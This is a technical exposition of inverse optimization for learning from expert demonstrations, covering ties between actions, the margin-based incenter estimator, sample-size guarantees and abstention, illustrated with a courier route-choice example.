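So far the expert has had one best action in every context, but actions can tie. If a courier's round trip has the same stops and takes equally long in either direction, the two directions have the same features and tie under every parameter, including the true one. The earlier version of Fatemi and colleagues treats two such actions as the same decision. When the tied actions have different features, the bounds still hold for the lenient definition of an error mentioned earlier, under which the policy errs only if the expert's and the learner's argmax sets do not overlap.

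The same constraints imply that, with probability at least 1−ε, the learned argmax set contains the action the expert would demonstrate in a fresh context. That action is also in the expert's own argmax set, so the two sets overlap. The theorem also requires the consistency set to have an interior, which a unique best action guaranteed when there were finitely many actions. But if a courier is indifferent between two routes with different features and takes each on different days, the records can restrict w to a single value, leaving the consistency set with no interior.

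An overlap is a weak guarantee, since the policy may still take an action that only the learner considers optimal. In the example with the square, the two sets overlap in every context, and yet the action (1, 0) is never optimal for the expert. Requiring the same action, on the other hand, can be too strict. A policy that drives the round trip in the opposite direction counts as wrong although the courier would not mind. What matters is usually whether the policy takes any action that is optimal for the expert, and the probability of failing at this lies between the other two:

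P(A_θ⋆(s) ∩ A_θ̂(s) = ∅) ≤ P(â(s) ∉ A_θ⋆(s)) ≤ P(â(s) ≠ a⋆(s)).

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this goal for question answering. A mathematics problem has many correct written solutions, and a learner needs to produce only one. Each training question comes with one correct answer, and the learner knows a class of candidate reward functions, each of which specifies the correct answers to every question. In one of their examples, every answer to every question is correct. The learner then needs no data to answer correctly, but no number of demonstrations is enough to reproduce how a particular demonstrator would answer infinitely many questions.

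They also show that consistency with the data is not enough. Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Only 0 is correct under the first, and both answers are correct under the second. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration is 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A learner that adopts the second may answer 1 to every new question and always be wrong. This is the tie problem again, since the second reward's argmax set, {0, 1}, always contains the demonstrated answer.

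Maximum likelihood solves the case above if the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers, because the smaller set makes the observed zeros more likely. It does not solve the problem in general. Suppose that 100 answers to a question are correct and the demonstrator always gives the same one. A false reward that accepts this answer and 98 wrong ones fits the data slightly better, since 1/99 is more than 1/100. The learner then answers correctly only about 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues can guarantee that, on most questions, this kind of learner gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest number of correct answers that any candidate reward allows.

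Their own method gives every candidate reward a weight, initially one. For each question, the learner gives the answer that candidates with the largest total weight accept. It then sees the demonstration, discards every candidate that rejects it, and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, doubling never adds more weight than discarding removes, so the total never grows. The true reward's weight, however, doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, even though it is never told when it has made one.

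For questions drawn at random, this gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/m after m correct demonstrations. The result covers finite classes of rewards. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether it extends to continuous parameters, which include linear scores such as the courier's. A direct implementation must also keep a weight for every candidate, which is impractical for large classes.

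For infinite hypothesis classes, having several correct answers can make learning much harder. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that sees one correct answer per example with one that sees the full set of correct answers. One of its examples has three possible answers. Under all but one hypothesis, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that sees one full set can tell which case holds and can then give the same correct answer to every question. A learner that sees only one answer per example cannot tell the cases apart if the demonstrator never gives answer 1. It might always be wrong if it answers 1, and it might do no better than guessing if it chooses between 2 and 3 on a new question.

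Even when demonstrations suffice, the learner may need many more demonstrations than full sets of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if each question has at most ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, even for classes that a learner could learn from about 1/ε full sets. With two correct answers per question, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations. This growth occurs for the worst classes, and some others of the same complexity need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

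A guarantee about sets can be enough if the policy may offer several actions and someone else chooses, as when a dispatcher picks from a shortlist of routes. The list must be short, so it can't be the whole edge of a square. Joshi and colleagues analyse a learner that gives k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the demonstrations are correct, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the base-(k+1) logarithm of the number of candidates, so giving three answers instead of one roughly halves it. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, find a larger benefit when the demonstrator may be suboptimal. Even a second answer reduces the worst-case requirement from about 1/ε² demonstrations to about 1/ε.

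## Using a margin to make the expert's action the only best one

A policy that has to act alone needs a single best action. The learner can make ties rare by requiring every demonstrated action to score higher than each alternative by a margin. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the scenario bound then applies to the action the policy takes, with the same formula for the number of demonstrations.

### A margin that grows with the difference between actions

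Let δ(s,a) = ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a⋆(s)) be the features of action a minus those of the expert's action. Ordinary consistency requires ⟨θ, δ(s_t,a)⟩ ≤ 0 for every alternative, which allows ties. The incenter loss adds the length of the difference:

ℓ^in_θ(s, a⋆(s)) = max over a of ( ⟨θ, δ(s,a)⟩ + ‖δ(s,a)‖ ).

Setting a = a⋆(s) gives zero, so the loss is never negative. It equals zero exactly when

⟨θ, δ(s,a)⟩ ≤ −‖δ(s,a)‖ for every available action a,

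which means that each alternative scores lower than the expert's action by at least the length of its feature difference. The incenter estimator solves

minimise J(θ) over all θ in d dimensions, subject to ℓ^in_θ(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T,

where the standard choice of J is the squared length ‖θ‖².

In the courier example, let the features be the minutes and the bad stops, each with a minus sign, and let both weights vary. Then θ = (p, q), and the earlier w is q/p. Route A was six minutes shorter than the courier's route B but had two more bad stops, so its feature difference from B is δ = (6, −2). The shortest θ that meets the required margin against all three rejected routes is about (2.38, 10.31), which gives w ≈ 4.33.

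| Rejected route | δ | Required margin ‖δ‖ | Margin under θ = (2.38, 10.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first morning | (6, −2) | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| C, first morning | (−14, 1) | 14.04 | 23.06 |
| 65 minutes, 1 bad stop, second morning | (−15, 2) | 15.13 | 15.13 |

The earlier estimate w = 3 fails because it gives A and B the same score however large p is. With w = 4.33, the learner no longer makes either of its earlier errors. Two bad stops now count as much as 8.65 minutes, so B beats A even though it takes six minutes longer. The learner also picks the courier's route on the later morning that required w to be at least 4.

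The program leaves out the normalising set Θ because the margin sets the scale. If the weight on minutes stayed at 1, no q could meet the margin, since route A would require q to be at least 6.16 and the second morning would require it to be negative. Scaling θ up widens every score difference, so any direction that gives the three alternatives strictly lower scores meets the margin once θ is large enough, while the zero vector never meets it. With J = ‖θ‖², a margin ten times as large would multiply the estimate by ten and leave the policy unchanged.

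### The middle of the consistency set

A vector θ has the required margin at all T demonstrations exactly when every point within distance 1 of θ is consistent. To see this, take one difference δ and move θ by one unit in the direction that raises the alternative's score fastest, which is δ/‖δ‖. The score difference becomes

⟨θ + δ/‖δ‖, δ⟩ = ⟨θ, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖.

If this is at most zero, no other move of the same length or less can put the alternative ahead.

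Without the restriction to Θ, the consistency set C_T is a cone with its tip at the origin. The margin keeps θ at least one unit inside each face of the cone, and minimising ‖θ‖² picks the shortest vector that satisfies this. A very long vector can be one unit from a face and still point almost along it, so picking the shortest vector makes the angle to the nearest face as large as possible. In the courier example, the cone lies between the directions w = 3 and w = 7.5, and the estimate is about 5.4 degrees from each.

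The estimate is 4.33 rather than 5.25, the midpoint of the interval from 3 to 7.5, because the estimator measures distance as an angle, and angles depend on the units of the features. If the firm recorded driving time in hours, the same two mornings would give an estimate equivalent to w ≈ 5.24. The guarantee below holds for either unit, provided the firm chooses it before seeing the data, but the two resulting policies would choose different actions on some mornings.

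Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) proposed the estimator in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, which appeared in *Operations Research* in 2025, as an alternative to the circumcenter of Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel. The circumcenter is the direction whose largest angle to any consistent parameter is as small as possible. It gives the best protection if an adversary picks the true parameter from the consistency set, but it can lie on the set's boundary. Similarly, in an obtuse triangle, the centre of the smallest enclosing circle is the midpoint of the longest side, while the centre of the largest circle that fits inside is always in the interior.

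Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also show that the circumcenter is hard to compute. Even checking how far one candidate is from the most distant consistent parameter means maximising a quadratic function over a polytope, which is NP-hard in general. Finding the incenter only requires solving a convex program. In their experiment with noiseless data, an expert chose values for six yes-or-no variables under four constraints, and each method learned from up to 100 decisions. The incenter predicted new decisions better than the circumcenter did, and computing all its results took 98 seconds, compared with 1,323 for the circumcenter. Two more elaborate methods that also select interior points did about as well as the incenter. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that staying away from the boundary may explain the improvement, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

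They also interpret the incenter as the estimate most robust to errors in the recorded data. After a feature difference δ is scaled to length 1, the shortest move that makes θ̂ score the two actions equally has length |⟨θ̂, δ⟩|/(‖θ̂‖‖δ‖). The incenter makes the smallest of these lengths as large as possible. In the courier example, A and B would tie if B took 2.65 minutes longer than the firm recorded.

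### A support vector machine for feature differences

With J = ‖θ‖², the incenter estimator is a familiar classifier. For each demonstration t and each rejected action a, define the unit vector

x_{t,a} = −δ(s_t,a)/‖δ(s_t,a)‖,

which points from the rejected action's features towards the expert's. Dividing each constraint by ‖δ‖ turns the program into

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to ⟨θ, x_{t,a}⟩ ≥ 1 for every t and every rejected a.

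This is a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap and allows no errors. The groups here are the vectors x_{t,a} and their negatives −x_{t,a}, and the separating hyperplane passes through the origin. The distance from this hyperplane to the nearest point is 1/‖θ̂‖. In the courier example, this is about 0.094, the sine of the 5.4-degree angle.

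Two of the three rejected routes in the table have exactly the required margin. They determine the estimate, as support vectors do in a classifier. Route C exceeds its required margin, so removing it would not change the estimate. Because the other two routes come from different mornings, the program has two support constraints, the most a program with two variables can have.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also allow other ways of measuring the difference between two actions. For yes-or-no variables, such as whether a route uses each road, the margin can be the number of variables on which the actions differ. If the learner also penalises margin violations instead of forbidding them, this leads to existing machine-learning methods for predicting structured objects, including maximum margin planning. If there are finitely many actions, the margin can instead be the same for every alternative.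 When actions vary continuously, an alternative can be almost identical to the expert's action, and no bounded θ can make all such alternatives score worse than the expert's action by the same fixed amount. A margin proportional to ‖δ‖ avoids this problem for many continuous action sets, though not all.

### From the margin to a guarantee on actions

Theorem 2.2 in the revised version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper adds one condition to the standing assumptions, which is that the consistency set C_T has a nonempty interior with probability one. Given at least N(ε,β) demonstrations, the incenter estimate θ̂ satisfies, with confidence 1−β,

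P( A_θ̂(s) = {a⋆(s)} ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The learned argmax set therefore contains only the expert's action in all but a fraction ε of new contexts. The tie-breaking rule has no effect in those contexts, so the action-level mismatch is at most ε.

The first step of the proof is to check that the program is a scenario program. For a fixed context and action, ⟨θ, δ(s,a)⟩ + ‖δ(s,a)‖ is a linear function of θ plus a constant. The incenter loss is the largest of these functions, so it is convex. As before, each demonstration contributes one constraint, and the constraints are independent draws.

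The program must also have a solution, and its feasible set must have an interior. Suppose C_T contains a ball of radius r around θ₀. Because C_T is a cone, dividing every vector in the ball by r gives a ball of radius 1 around θ₀/r that also lies in C_T. The vector θ₀/r therefore has the required margin. Doubling it doubles the margin, so every vector within distance 1 of 2θ₀/r still has the required margin, and the feasible set has an interior. The squared length is strictly convex, so the minimiser is unique.

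Campi and Garatti's theorem now applies to these constraints. If T ≥ N(ε,β), then with probability at least 1−β,

P( ℓ^in_θ̂(s, a⋆(s)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

for a fresh context s. It remains to show that the expert's action is the only best one whenever the loss is at most zero. Take any other action a in such a context. The expert's best action is unique, so ⟨θ⋆, δ(s,a)⟩ < 0. This rules out δ(s,a) = 0, since a zero difference would make the two scores equal. The length ‖δ(s,a)‖ is therefore positive, and the margin gives

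⟨θ̂, δ(s,a)⟩ ≤ −‖δ(s,a)‖ < 0.

Every alternative scores strictly below the expert's action, which completes the proof.

The earlier version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper also assumed that the features are bounded and that different actions always have different features. The revised proof needs neither assumption, because it only has to distinguish the expert's action from the alternatives, and the uniqueness of the expert's choice is enough for that.

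### Why the stronger guarantee needs no more data

Adding the margin does not increase the number of demonstrations needed. For any fixed θ, the stricter requirement fails in more contexts, but the learner chooses θ̂ to meet that requirement on the training data. The scenario theorem then bounds how often θ̂ fails the same requirement in a fresh context. Its formula depends on the number of variables and not on how strict the constraints are, so ten parameters, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05 still require 1,568 demonstrations.

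Adding the margin does require somewhat more demonstrations, but the difference doesn't appear in Fatemi and colleagues' analysis because they use d for both programs. The set-level program has at most d−1 free coordinates, while the incenter program uses all d. Counting only free coordinates, the set-level guarantee would need about 1,440 demonstrations in this case and the action-level guarantee 1,568. In the courier example, the numbers are 299 and 473.

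The guarantee can also be much too conservative, because it counts a context as a failure whenever the expert's action leads by less than the full margin. On the later courier morning, the options were 70 minutes with 3 bad stops and 74 minutes with 2. The incenter estimate gives her choice a lead of 0.78, but the required margin is 4.12. The policy takes the right route, but the morning still counts towards the theorem's ε.

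In this example, any new morning that would narrow w's interval of 3 to 7.5 fails the margin requirement. The policy errs only if the morning's lower limit for w is between 4.33 and the courier's true value of 5. A policy can therefore perform much better than its guarantee, by an amount that depends on the distribution of contexts.

### The example with the square

The margin also rules out the estimate (1, 0, 0), which tied along a whole edge of the square in the earlier example. In context 0, the corner (1, 1) differs from the expert's action by δ = (0, 2, 0). The estimate gives this difference a score of zero, so the incenter loss is at least 0 + 2 = 2, and the constraint fails. Multiplying the estimate by a constant does not help, since the score difference stays at zero.

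Fatemi and colleagues give θ = (2, −2, 6) as a vector that satisfies the constraints. For a fixed θ, the expression inside the incenter loss is convex in the action here, so its maximum over the square occurs at a corner. In each context, we therefore only need to check the three corners that the expert rejects.

| Context | Rejected corner | δ | ⟨θ, δ⟩ | ‖δ‖ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | −4 | 2 | −2 |
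| 0 | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0, 0) | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2, 0) | −8 | 2.83 | −5.17 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −2, −2) | −8 | 2.83 | −5.17 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0, 0) | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2, −2) | −12 | 3.46 | −8.54 |

All the sums are negative, so the constraints hold. The learned score is 2a₁ − 2a₂ in context 0, where the only best action is (1, −1), and 2a₁ + 4a₂ in context 1, where the only best action is (1, 1). These are also the only best actions for the expert.

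A shorter vector than this one also has the required margin. The corners in context 0 require θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ −1, and context 1 adds θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ √2. Once both contexts have appeared in the data, the estimator with J = ‖θ‖² therefore returns (1, −1, 1 + √2), or about (1, −1, 2.41).

The incenter policy makes no errors once both contexts have appeared in the demonstrations. Even with the margin, a learner that has seen only context 0 returns (1, −1, 0), which picks the wrong action, (1, −1), in context 1. The chance that ten demonstrations all come from the same context is about 0.2%.

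The margin has a similar effect on the courier whose first morning recurs 30% of the time. Once the data include that morning, the estimate is strictly above w = 3 and the recurring tie disappears. But the smallest consistent w had the advantage of never exceeding a new morning's upper limit. The incenter can exceed it, so the upper limits must also be learned from the data. The theorem covers both kinds of error.

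### When the consistency set has no interior

As with the set-level bound, the interior condition holds automatically if every context offers finitely many actions and the expert's best action is unique. Moving θ⋆ by a distance u changes a score difference by at most u‖δ‖, so every parameter within distance

min over t and rejected a of −⟨θ⋆, δ(s_t,a)⟩/‖δ(s_t,a)‖

of θ⋆ is consistent. For the courier, with θ⋆ = (1, 5), this distance is 0.33. It can shrink as more mornings arrive, but it remains positive for any finite data set, and the theorem does not depend on its size.

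The same argument covers infinite action sets that fill a polygon, such as a square, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, provided the features are linear in the action and the expert's unique best action is a corner. If no other corner scores higher than the expert's action, no mixture of corners does either, so we only need to compare the expert's action with the finitely many other corners.

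A curved boundary can make the condition fail. Let the actions be all vectors of length at most 1 in two or more dimensions, such as the velocities available to a vehicle with a speed limit. Let each context s apply a known rotation R_s to the action, so that ψ(s,a) = R_s a. The expert's best action has length 1 and, after the rotation, points in the direction of θ⋆. The learner can undo the rotation, so it can recover the direction of θ⋆ exactly from a single demonstration. The consistency set is therefore one ray, including the origin, and has no interior.

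No vector on this ray can provide the margin. Consider another action of length 1 at an angle φ from the expert's. Its score is lower by

‖θ‖(1 − cos φ) = 2‖θ‖ sin²(φ/2),

while its feature difference has length 2 sin(φ/2). The margin therefore requires ‖θ‖ sin(φ/2) ≥ 1. An alternative one degree away requires ‖θ‖ to be at least 115, and one a tenth of a degree away requires at least 1,146. The ball contains alternatives at every angle, however small, so no finite θ is long enough. Nearby actions lose by an amount proportional to φ², but the required margin shrinks only in proportion to φ.

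The incenter program has no solution here and the theorem gives no guarantee, but the learning problem is unusually easy. With Θ restored, one demonstration leaves θ⋆ as the only consistent parameter, so the ordinary program without a margin returns θ⋆, which selects the expert's action in every new context. The interior can therefore be missing because the data determine θ very precisely. It can also be missing because the expert is indifferent between actions, like the courier who alternated between two equally good routes, and then no margin can separate the actions she took. A designer whose program is infeasible should find out which of these is the cause, or whether the expert made a mistake.

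A single demonstration from the ball makes the program infeasible, no matter how many demonstrations with finite action sets accompany it. The condition must therefore hold in every context that can occur, and a designer should check it before relying on the theorem.

### Solving the program

For finite action sets, the incenter program has a quadratic objective and one linear constraint for each rejected action in each demonstration. With 1,568 demonstrations and 15 actions in each, there are 21,952 constraints, which standard software can handle. But a delivery route with 20 stops can be ordered in more than 10¹⁸ ways, too many for the learner to list.

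One remedy is to start with a few alternatives, solve the program, and then find the route that most violates the margin for each demonstration. The learner adds these routes and repeats until it finds no violation. The final solution then solves the full program exactly. The search resembles ordinary route planning, except that it favours routes that differ from the courier's. If the margin counts the roads on which two routes differ, it is linear in the yes-or-no variables, and the firm can use its existing route planner for the search. The proof of the action-level guarantee still holds with this margin, because it requires only that every alternative have a positive margin.

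For larger problems, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues developed an algorithm that processes one randomly chosen demonstration at a time, finds a strong alternative to the expert's action, and adjusts θ to favour the expert's action. This search can be approximate. The algorithm minimises the average loss plus a penalty on θ, so it does not enforce every constraint. It therefore suits large or inconsistent data sets, but the scenario theorem does not cover its output.

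Fatemi and colleagues propose a simpler method, based on a step size due to Polyak, that has no parameters to tune. It looks for a consistent vector and does not use the margin. Let

f_T(θ) = max over t and a of ⟨θ, δ(s_t,a)⟩,

which is zero when θ is consistent and positive otherwise. At each step, the method finds the rejected action with the largest lead over the expert's action and replaces θ by

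θ − (f_T(θ)/‖δ‖²) δ,

where δ is that action's feature difference. Taking the inner product with δ shows that the new lead is f_T(θ) − f_T(θ) = 0. Each step thus moves θ just far enough to turn the worst violation into a tie.

In the courier example, if the method starts at θ = (1, 1), route A leads route B by 4. One step moves the estimate to (0.4, 1.2), where w = 3, and the method stops because the estimate is now consistent with both mornings. From (1, 10), one step leads to w = 7.5, the other end of the interval. The method therefore reaches the boundary that the incenter avoids, and the starting point determines which end it reaches.

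With more demonstrations, correcting one violation can create another, but each step still reduces the squared distance to every consistent vector by at least f_T(θ)²/‖δ‖². These reductions cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance, so after N steps the smallest violation so far is at most a constant divided by √N. This bound does not guarantee that the violation reaches zero in a finite number of steps. The zero vector is also consistent, so the learner should start away from the origin.

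Each step requires one pass over the T|A| demonstration-action pairs, where |A| is the number of actions. Fatemi and colleagues compare this with worst-case computation proportional to (T|A|)³ per iteration of a general interior-point solver. That comparison favours their method, because a solver that exploits a small number of parameters can need far less computation, and interior-point methods usually need few iterations.

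This is the iterative method mentioned earlier. The revised paper contains no proved guarantee for it, because its output may lie outside the consistency set. Even if the output were in the set, the scenario theorem would not apply, because the output depends on the method's starting point and path rather than on a J fixed in advance.

An appendix to the earlier version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper tries to explain why T Polyak steps gave about the same error in simulations as the exact solution. It allows every demonstration the same violation γ and treats γ as an extra variable, so the scenario theorem applies with d+1 variables. If the features are bounded and sufficiently varied, the action-level mismatch is then at most a constant times ε plus a constant times γ²/‖θ̂‖². After T steps, γ is of order 1/√T, so the second term is of order 1/T, like the first. But this bound holds for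 the exact solution of the program with the extra variable, and the appendix does not show that the Polyak method finds that solution. The revised version omits the appendix and leaves a theory of approximate solutions to future work.

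## Two other routes to a single action: varied features and abstention

The incenter estimator removes ties by changing how the learner picks its parameter. The learner can instead keep its usual estimate and tie-breaking rule and assume that the features vary enough to make ties rare, or it can act only when the demonstrations leave one possible action and otherwise ask the expert. The first approach's assumption is too strong for any problem with something to learn. In the noiseless case, the second approach never leads to a wrong action, but the learner may have to ask often.

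### A bound for features that vary in every direction

The earlier version of the paper by Fatemi and colleagues contains a theorem that applies to any fixed tie-breaking rule. It requires that no feature vector be longer than some constant C, so that the difference δ between two actions' features is never longer than B = 2C. It also requires what they call covariance diversity. Take any θ in Θ whose policy sometimes disagrees with the expert, and look only at the contexts where it does. Let δ be the features of the policy's action minus those of the expert's action. There must be one number λ > 0 such that, for every such θ and every vector u of length 1,

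E[ ⟨u, δ⟩² | the policy and the expert disagree ] ≥ λ.

In other words, the differences between wrong and right actions must not all lie close to a single hyperplane. If T ≥ N(ε,β), the theorem then guarantees with confidence 1−β that

P(a⋆(s) ≠ â(s)) ≤ εB²/λ.

The proof bounds the mean squared loss from both sides. Let ℓ(s) = ⟨θ̂, δ⟩ be the lead of the policy's action over the expert's under the learned score. It is never negative, because the policy takes a highest-scoring action. By the set-level guarantee, it is positive in at most a share ε of contexts, and it never exceeds ‖θ̂‖B. Therefore

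E[ℓ(s)²] ≤ ε‖θ̂‖²B².

For the other side, let m be the action-level mismatch. Dropping the contexts where the two agree can only lower the average, and covariance diversity applies to the rest in the direction of θ̂:

E[ℓ(s)²] ≥ m · E[⟨θ̂, δ⟩² | disagreement] ≥ mλ‖θ̂‖².

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by λ‖θ̂‖², which is positive because Θ excludes the zero vector, gives m ≤ εB²/λ.

In a tie error, the lead ℓ(s) is zero. If all disagreements were tie errors, their average squared lead would be zero, which would violate the assumption. In the example with the square, the estimate (1, 0, 0) produces only tie errors, so it violates the assumption for every λ.

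The factor B²/λ increases the number of demonstrations needed. Summing the diversity condition over d perpendicular directions gives E[‖δ‖² | disagreement] ≥ dλ. The left-hand side is at most B², so B²/λ is at least d. With ten parameters, a guarantee of 1% action-level mismatch therefore requires a set-level guarantee of 0.1% or less. At 95% confidence, that takes 15,702 demonstrations, compared with 1,568 for the incenter. The figure of 15,702 is for the best case, where all the differences have length B and are spread evenly in every direction. If B²/λ were 100, the learner would need about 157,000.

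### Why the assumption fails

Fatemi and colleagues describe covariance diversity as a standard nondegeneracy condition, related to conditions used for bandit problems and identifying dynamical systems. But here the average is taken only over contexts where the policy is wrong, and those contexts change with θ. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how restrictive this is.

Suppose the policies of θ and θ⋆ take different actions in some context. The policy's action scores at least as high under θ as the expert's, so ⟨θ, δ⟩ ≥ 0, while ⟨θ⋆, δ⟩ < 0. Subtracting gives

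|⟨θ⋆, δ⟩| ≤ ⟨θ − θ⋆, δ⟩ ≤ ‖θ − θ⋆‖B.

If θ is close to θ⋆, then wherever θ disagrees with the expert, θ⋆ scores the expert's action only slightly above the one θ picks. Covariance diversity in the direction of θ⋆ requires the average of ⟨θ⋆, δ⟩² over the contexts where θ disagrees with the expert to be at least λ‖θ⋆‖². So any θ closer to θ⋆ than ‖θ⋆‖√λ/B must agree with the expert in almost every context.

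Continuous contexts usually violate this requirement. Suppose each of the courier's mornings gives a lower limit on w, and these limits are spread continuously up to her true value of 5. Then w = 4.99 is wrong on the few mornings with limits between 4.99 and 5, and w = 4.999 is wrong on fewer, but every neighbourhood of 5 contains values that are wrong on some mornings.

With discrete contexts, the parameters near θ⋆ may all agree with the expert, but the assumption then fails further away. Suppose the courier's first morning recurs, and no other morning has a limit between 2 and 5. Every w between 3 and 5 gives the same choices as the courier, apart from the tie at 3. At w = 2.99, the learner takes route A instead of B on the recurring morning, and A leads by only 0.02. The assumption then requires λ to be at most 0.00004, so B²/λ is at least about a million. As w approaches 3 from below,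 the lead and the largest permissible λ both approach zero.

The same thing happens in every problem that meets the theorem's other conditions. If some θ in Θ sometimes disagrees with the expert, the straight line from θ⋆ to θ lies in Θ, because Θ is convex. At the point on this line where disagreements begin, no wrong action has a lead yet, and a step of length r beyond it can create a lead of at most rB. The average squared lead over the disagreements is then at most r²B², which falls to zero as r does, while the parameter's length stays away from zero. No positive λ can therefore satisfy covariance diversity for all the parameters on the line. The assumption can hold only if every parameter in Θ already reproduces the expert's actions almost everywhere, in which case the learner needs no demonstrations.

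Requiring the assumption only for the learned θ̂, the only place the proof uses it, does not help much. By the inequality above, B²/λ would be at least ‖θ⋆‖²/‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² whenever θ̂ makes some errors. For the courier, with θ⋆ = (1, 5), an estimate of w = 4.99 gives a factor of at least 260,000. If the distance between θ̂ and θ⋆ shrinks like 1/T, the factor grows like T². Since ε shrinks only like 1/T, more data would make the bound worse.

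Fatemi and colleagues leave the theorem out of the revised version, where Theorem 2.2 is now the incenter theorem. The earlier version's appendix on approximate solutions relies on the same assumption, so the same objection applies to it.

With finitely many actions, the earlier condition that feature differences have a probability density still rules out ties, without any extra factor. This condition concerns how the features vary over all contexts, not just those where a particular policy is wrong.

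### Acting only when every consistent parameter agrees

A learner that can ask for help can keep the whole consistency set C_T instead of choosing one parameter, and act only if some action is best under every parameter in the set. After the courier's first two mornings, every w between 3 and 7.5 is possible. Suppose the next morning offers 60 minutes with 4 bad stops or 64 minutes with 2. The longer route is better whenever w is more than 2, so the learner takes it. On the later morning that offered 70 minutes with 3 bad stops or 74 minutes with 2, the longer route is better only if w is more than 4. The possible values of w fall on both sides of 4, so the learner abstains and asks the courier.

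With more parameters, linear programs can carry out this check. To test action a in a new context s, the learner solves the following problem for each alternative a′:

maximise ⟨θ, ψ(s,a′) − ψ(s,a)⟩ over θ in C_T, with every coordinate of θ between −1 and 1.

C_T is defined by linear inequalities if each training context has finitely many actions. The coordinates are bounded because C_T is a cone, so any positive value could otherwise grow without limit. If the maximum is zero, no consistent parameter ranks a′ above a. If the maximum is zero for every alternative, a is certified. The learner only needs to test actions that are best under a consistent parameter it already has, such as the incenter estimate. If that estimate has a single best action among 15, the test takes 14 linear programs.

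In the noiseless case, a certified action is always the expert's action. The true parameter θ⋆ is in C_T, so the certified action is best under θ⋆, and the expert's best action is unique. This argument does not involve ε or β, or require the contexts to be independent or to come from one distribution. If the firm sends its courier's policy to another city, a certified route is still the one she would choose, provided her preferences stay the same and the features still capture them. The move can only change how often the policy abstains.

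The test also has a geometric form. By Farkas' lemma, every consistent parameter ranks a at least as high as a′ exactly when ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a′) is a sum of nonnegative multiples of differences already in the data, each of them a demonstrated action's features minus those of an action the expert rejected. In the morning with 60 or 64 minutes, the longer route's features minus the shorter route's are (−4, 2). The courier's choice of B over A gave the difference (−6, 2), and her choice on the second morning gave (15, −2). Since

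(−4, 2) = (11/9)(−6, 2) + (2/9)(15, −2),

any score that explains her first two choices must also prefer the longer route here.

The check is harder when the learner cannot list every action. With 20 stops, there are too many alternative routes to solve a linear program for each. Searching over θ and a′ together is not a linear program, because the objective multiplies one by the other. A firm could limit each morning to a shortlist of routes, but the certificate would then cover only the shortlist.

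### How often the learner has to ask

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study selective classifiers, which may decline to answer. A selective classifier's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the risk usually lowers the coverage. Without noise, a learner can reduce the risk to zero by answering only when all the classifiers consistent with its data agree. The remaining problem is to determine how many cases it can still answer.

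The leave-one-out argument used earlier for set-level error answers this for linear scores. Take T+1 demonstrations, set one aside, and ask whether the other T certify its action. They do so exactly when the constraint from the demonstration set aside is redundant, meaning that removing it leaves the consistency set unchanged. By symmetry, the average probability of abstaining after T demonstrations is therefore

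E[number of non-redundant demonstrations among T+1] / (T+1).

For set-level mismatch, the corresponding count was at most d because there can be at most d support constraints. But a constraint can be non-redundant without being a support constraint, since it may cut off a distant corner of the consistency set. The number of non-redundant constraints has no general limit in terms of d.

The courier has a single unknown weight, so at most two mornings determine its interval, one for the highest lower limit and one for the lowest upper limit. After T mornings, the policy therefore abstains on at most 2/(T+1) of new mornings on average, which is 1% when T = 199. We can also get a high-probability guarantee by treating the two ends of the interval as the variables of a scenario program, where a new morning violates the solution if it would narrow the interval. With d = 2 variables, 473 mornings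 are enough to be 95% confident that the policy will abstain at most 1% of the time.

The incenter needs this same number in the courier example for a 1% action-level guarantee. With one free weight, any new morning that would narrow the interval also fails the incenter's margin, so the same mornings count against both guarantees. With more weights the guarantees differ, because the margin guarantee only requires a new constraint to leave a ball around θ̂ intact, whereas certification requires it to leave the whole consistency set intact.

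This difference can reach its maximum with only three parameters. In an invented example, each context is a random direction s on the unit circle, and the expert can stay or go. Staying has features (0, 0, 0) and going has features (−1, s₁, s₂). The true parameter is (1, 0, 0), so staying always scores 0, going always scores −1, and the expert always stays. If we fix the first weight at 1 and write x for the other two, the demonstration in context s_t requires ⟨s_t, x⟩ ≤ 1. The boundary of this constraint is the line tangent to the unit circle at s_t.

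A new direction s almost surely differs from all the earlier ones. The point s on the circle then satisfies every earlier constraint strictly, so a point slightly beyond it is still consistent, and at that point going is better than staying. The learner therefore abstains in every new context, however many times it has seen the expert stay. On the same data, the incenter estimator gives an average action-level mismatch of at most 3/(T+1). Requiring zero risk can thus reduce coverage to zero, even in a problem that is easy for a learner that is allowed a small error.

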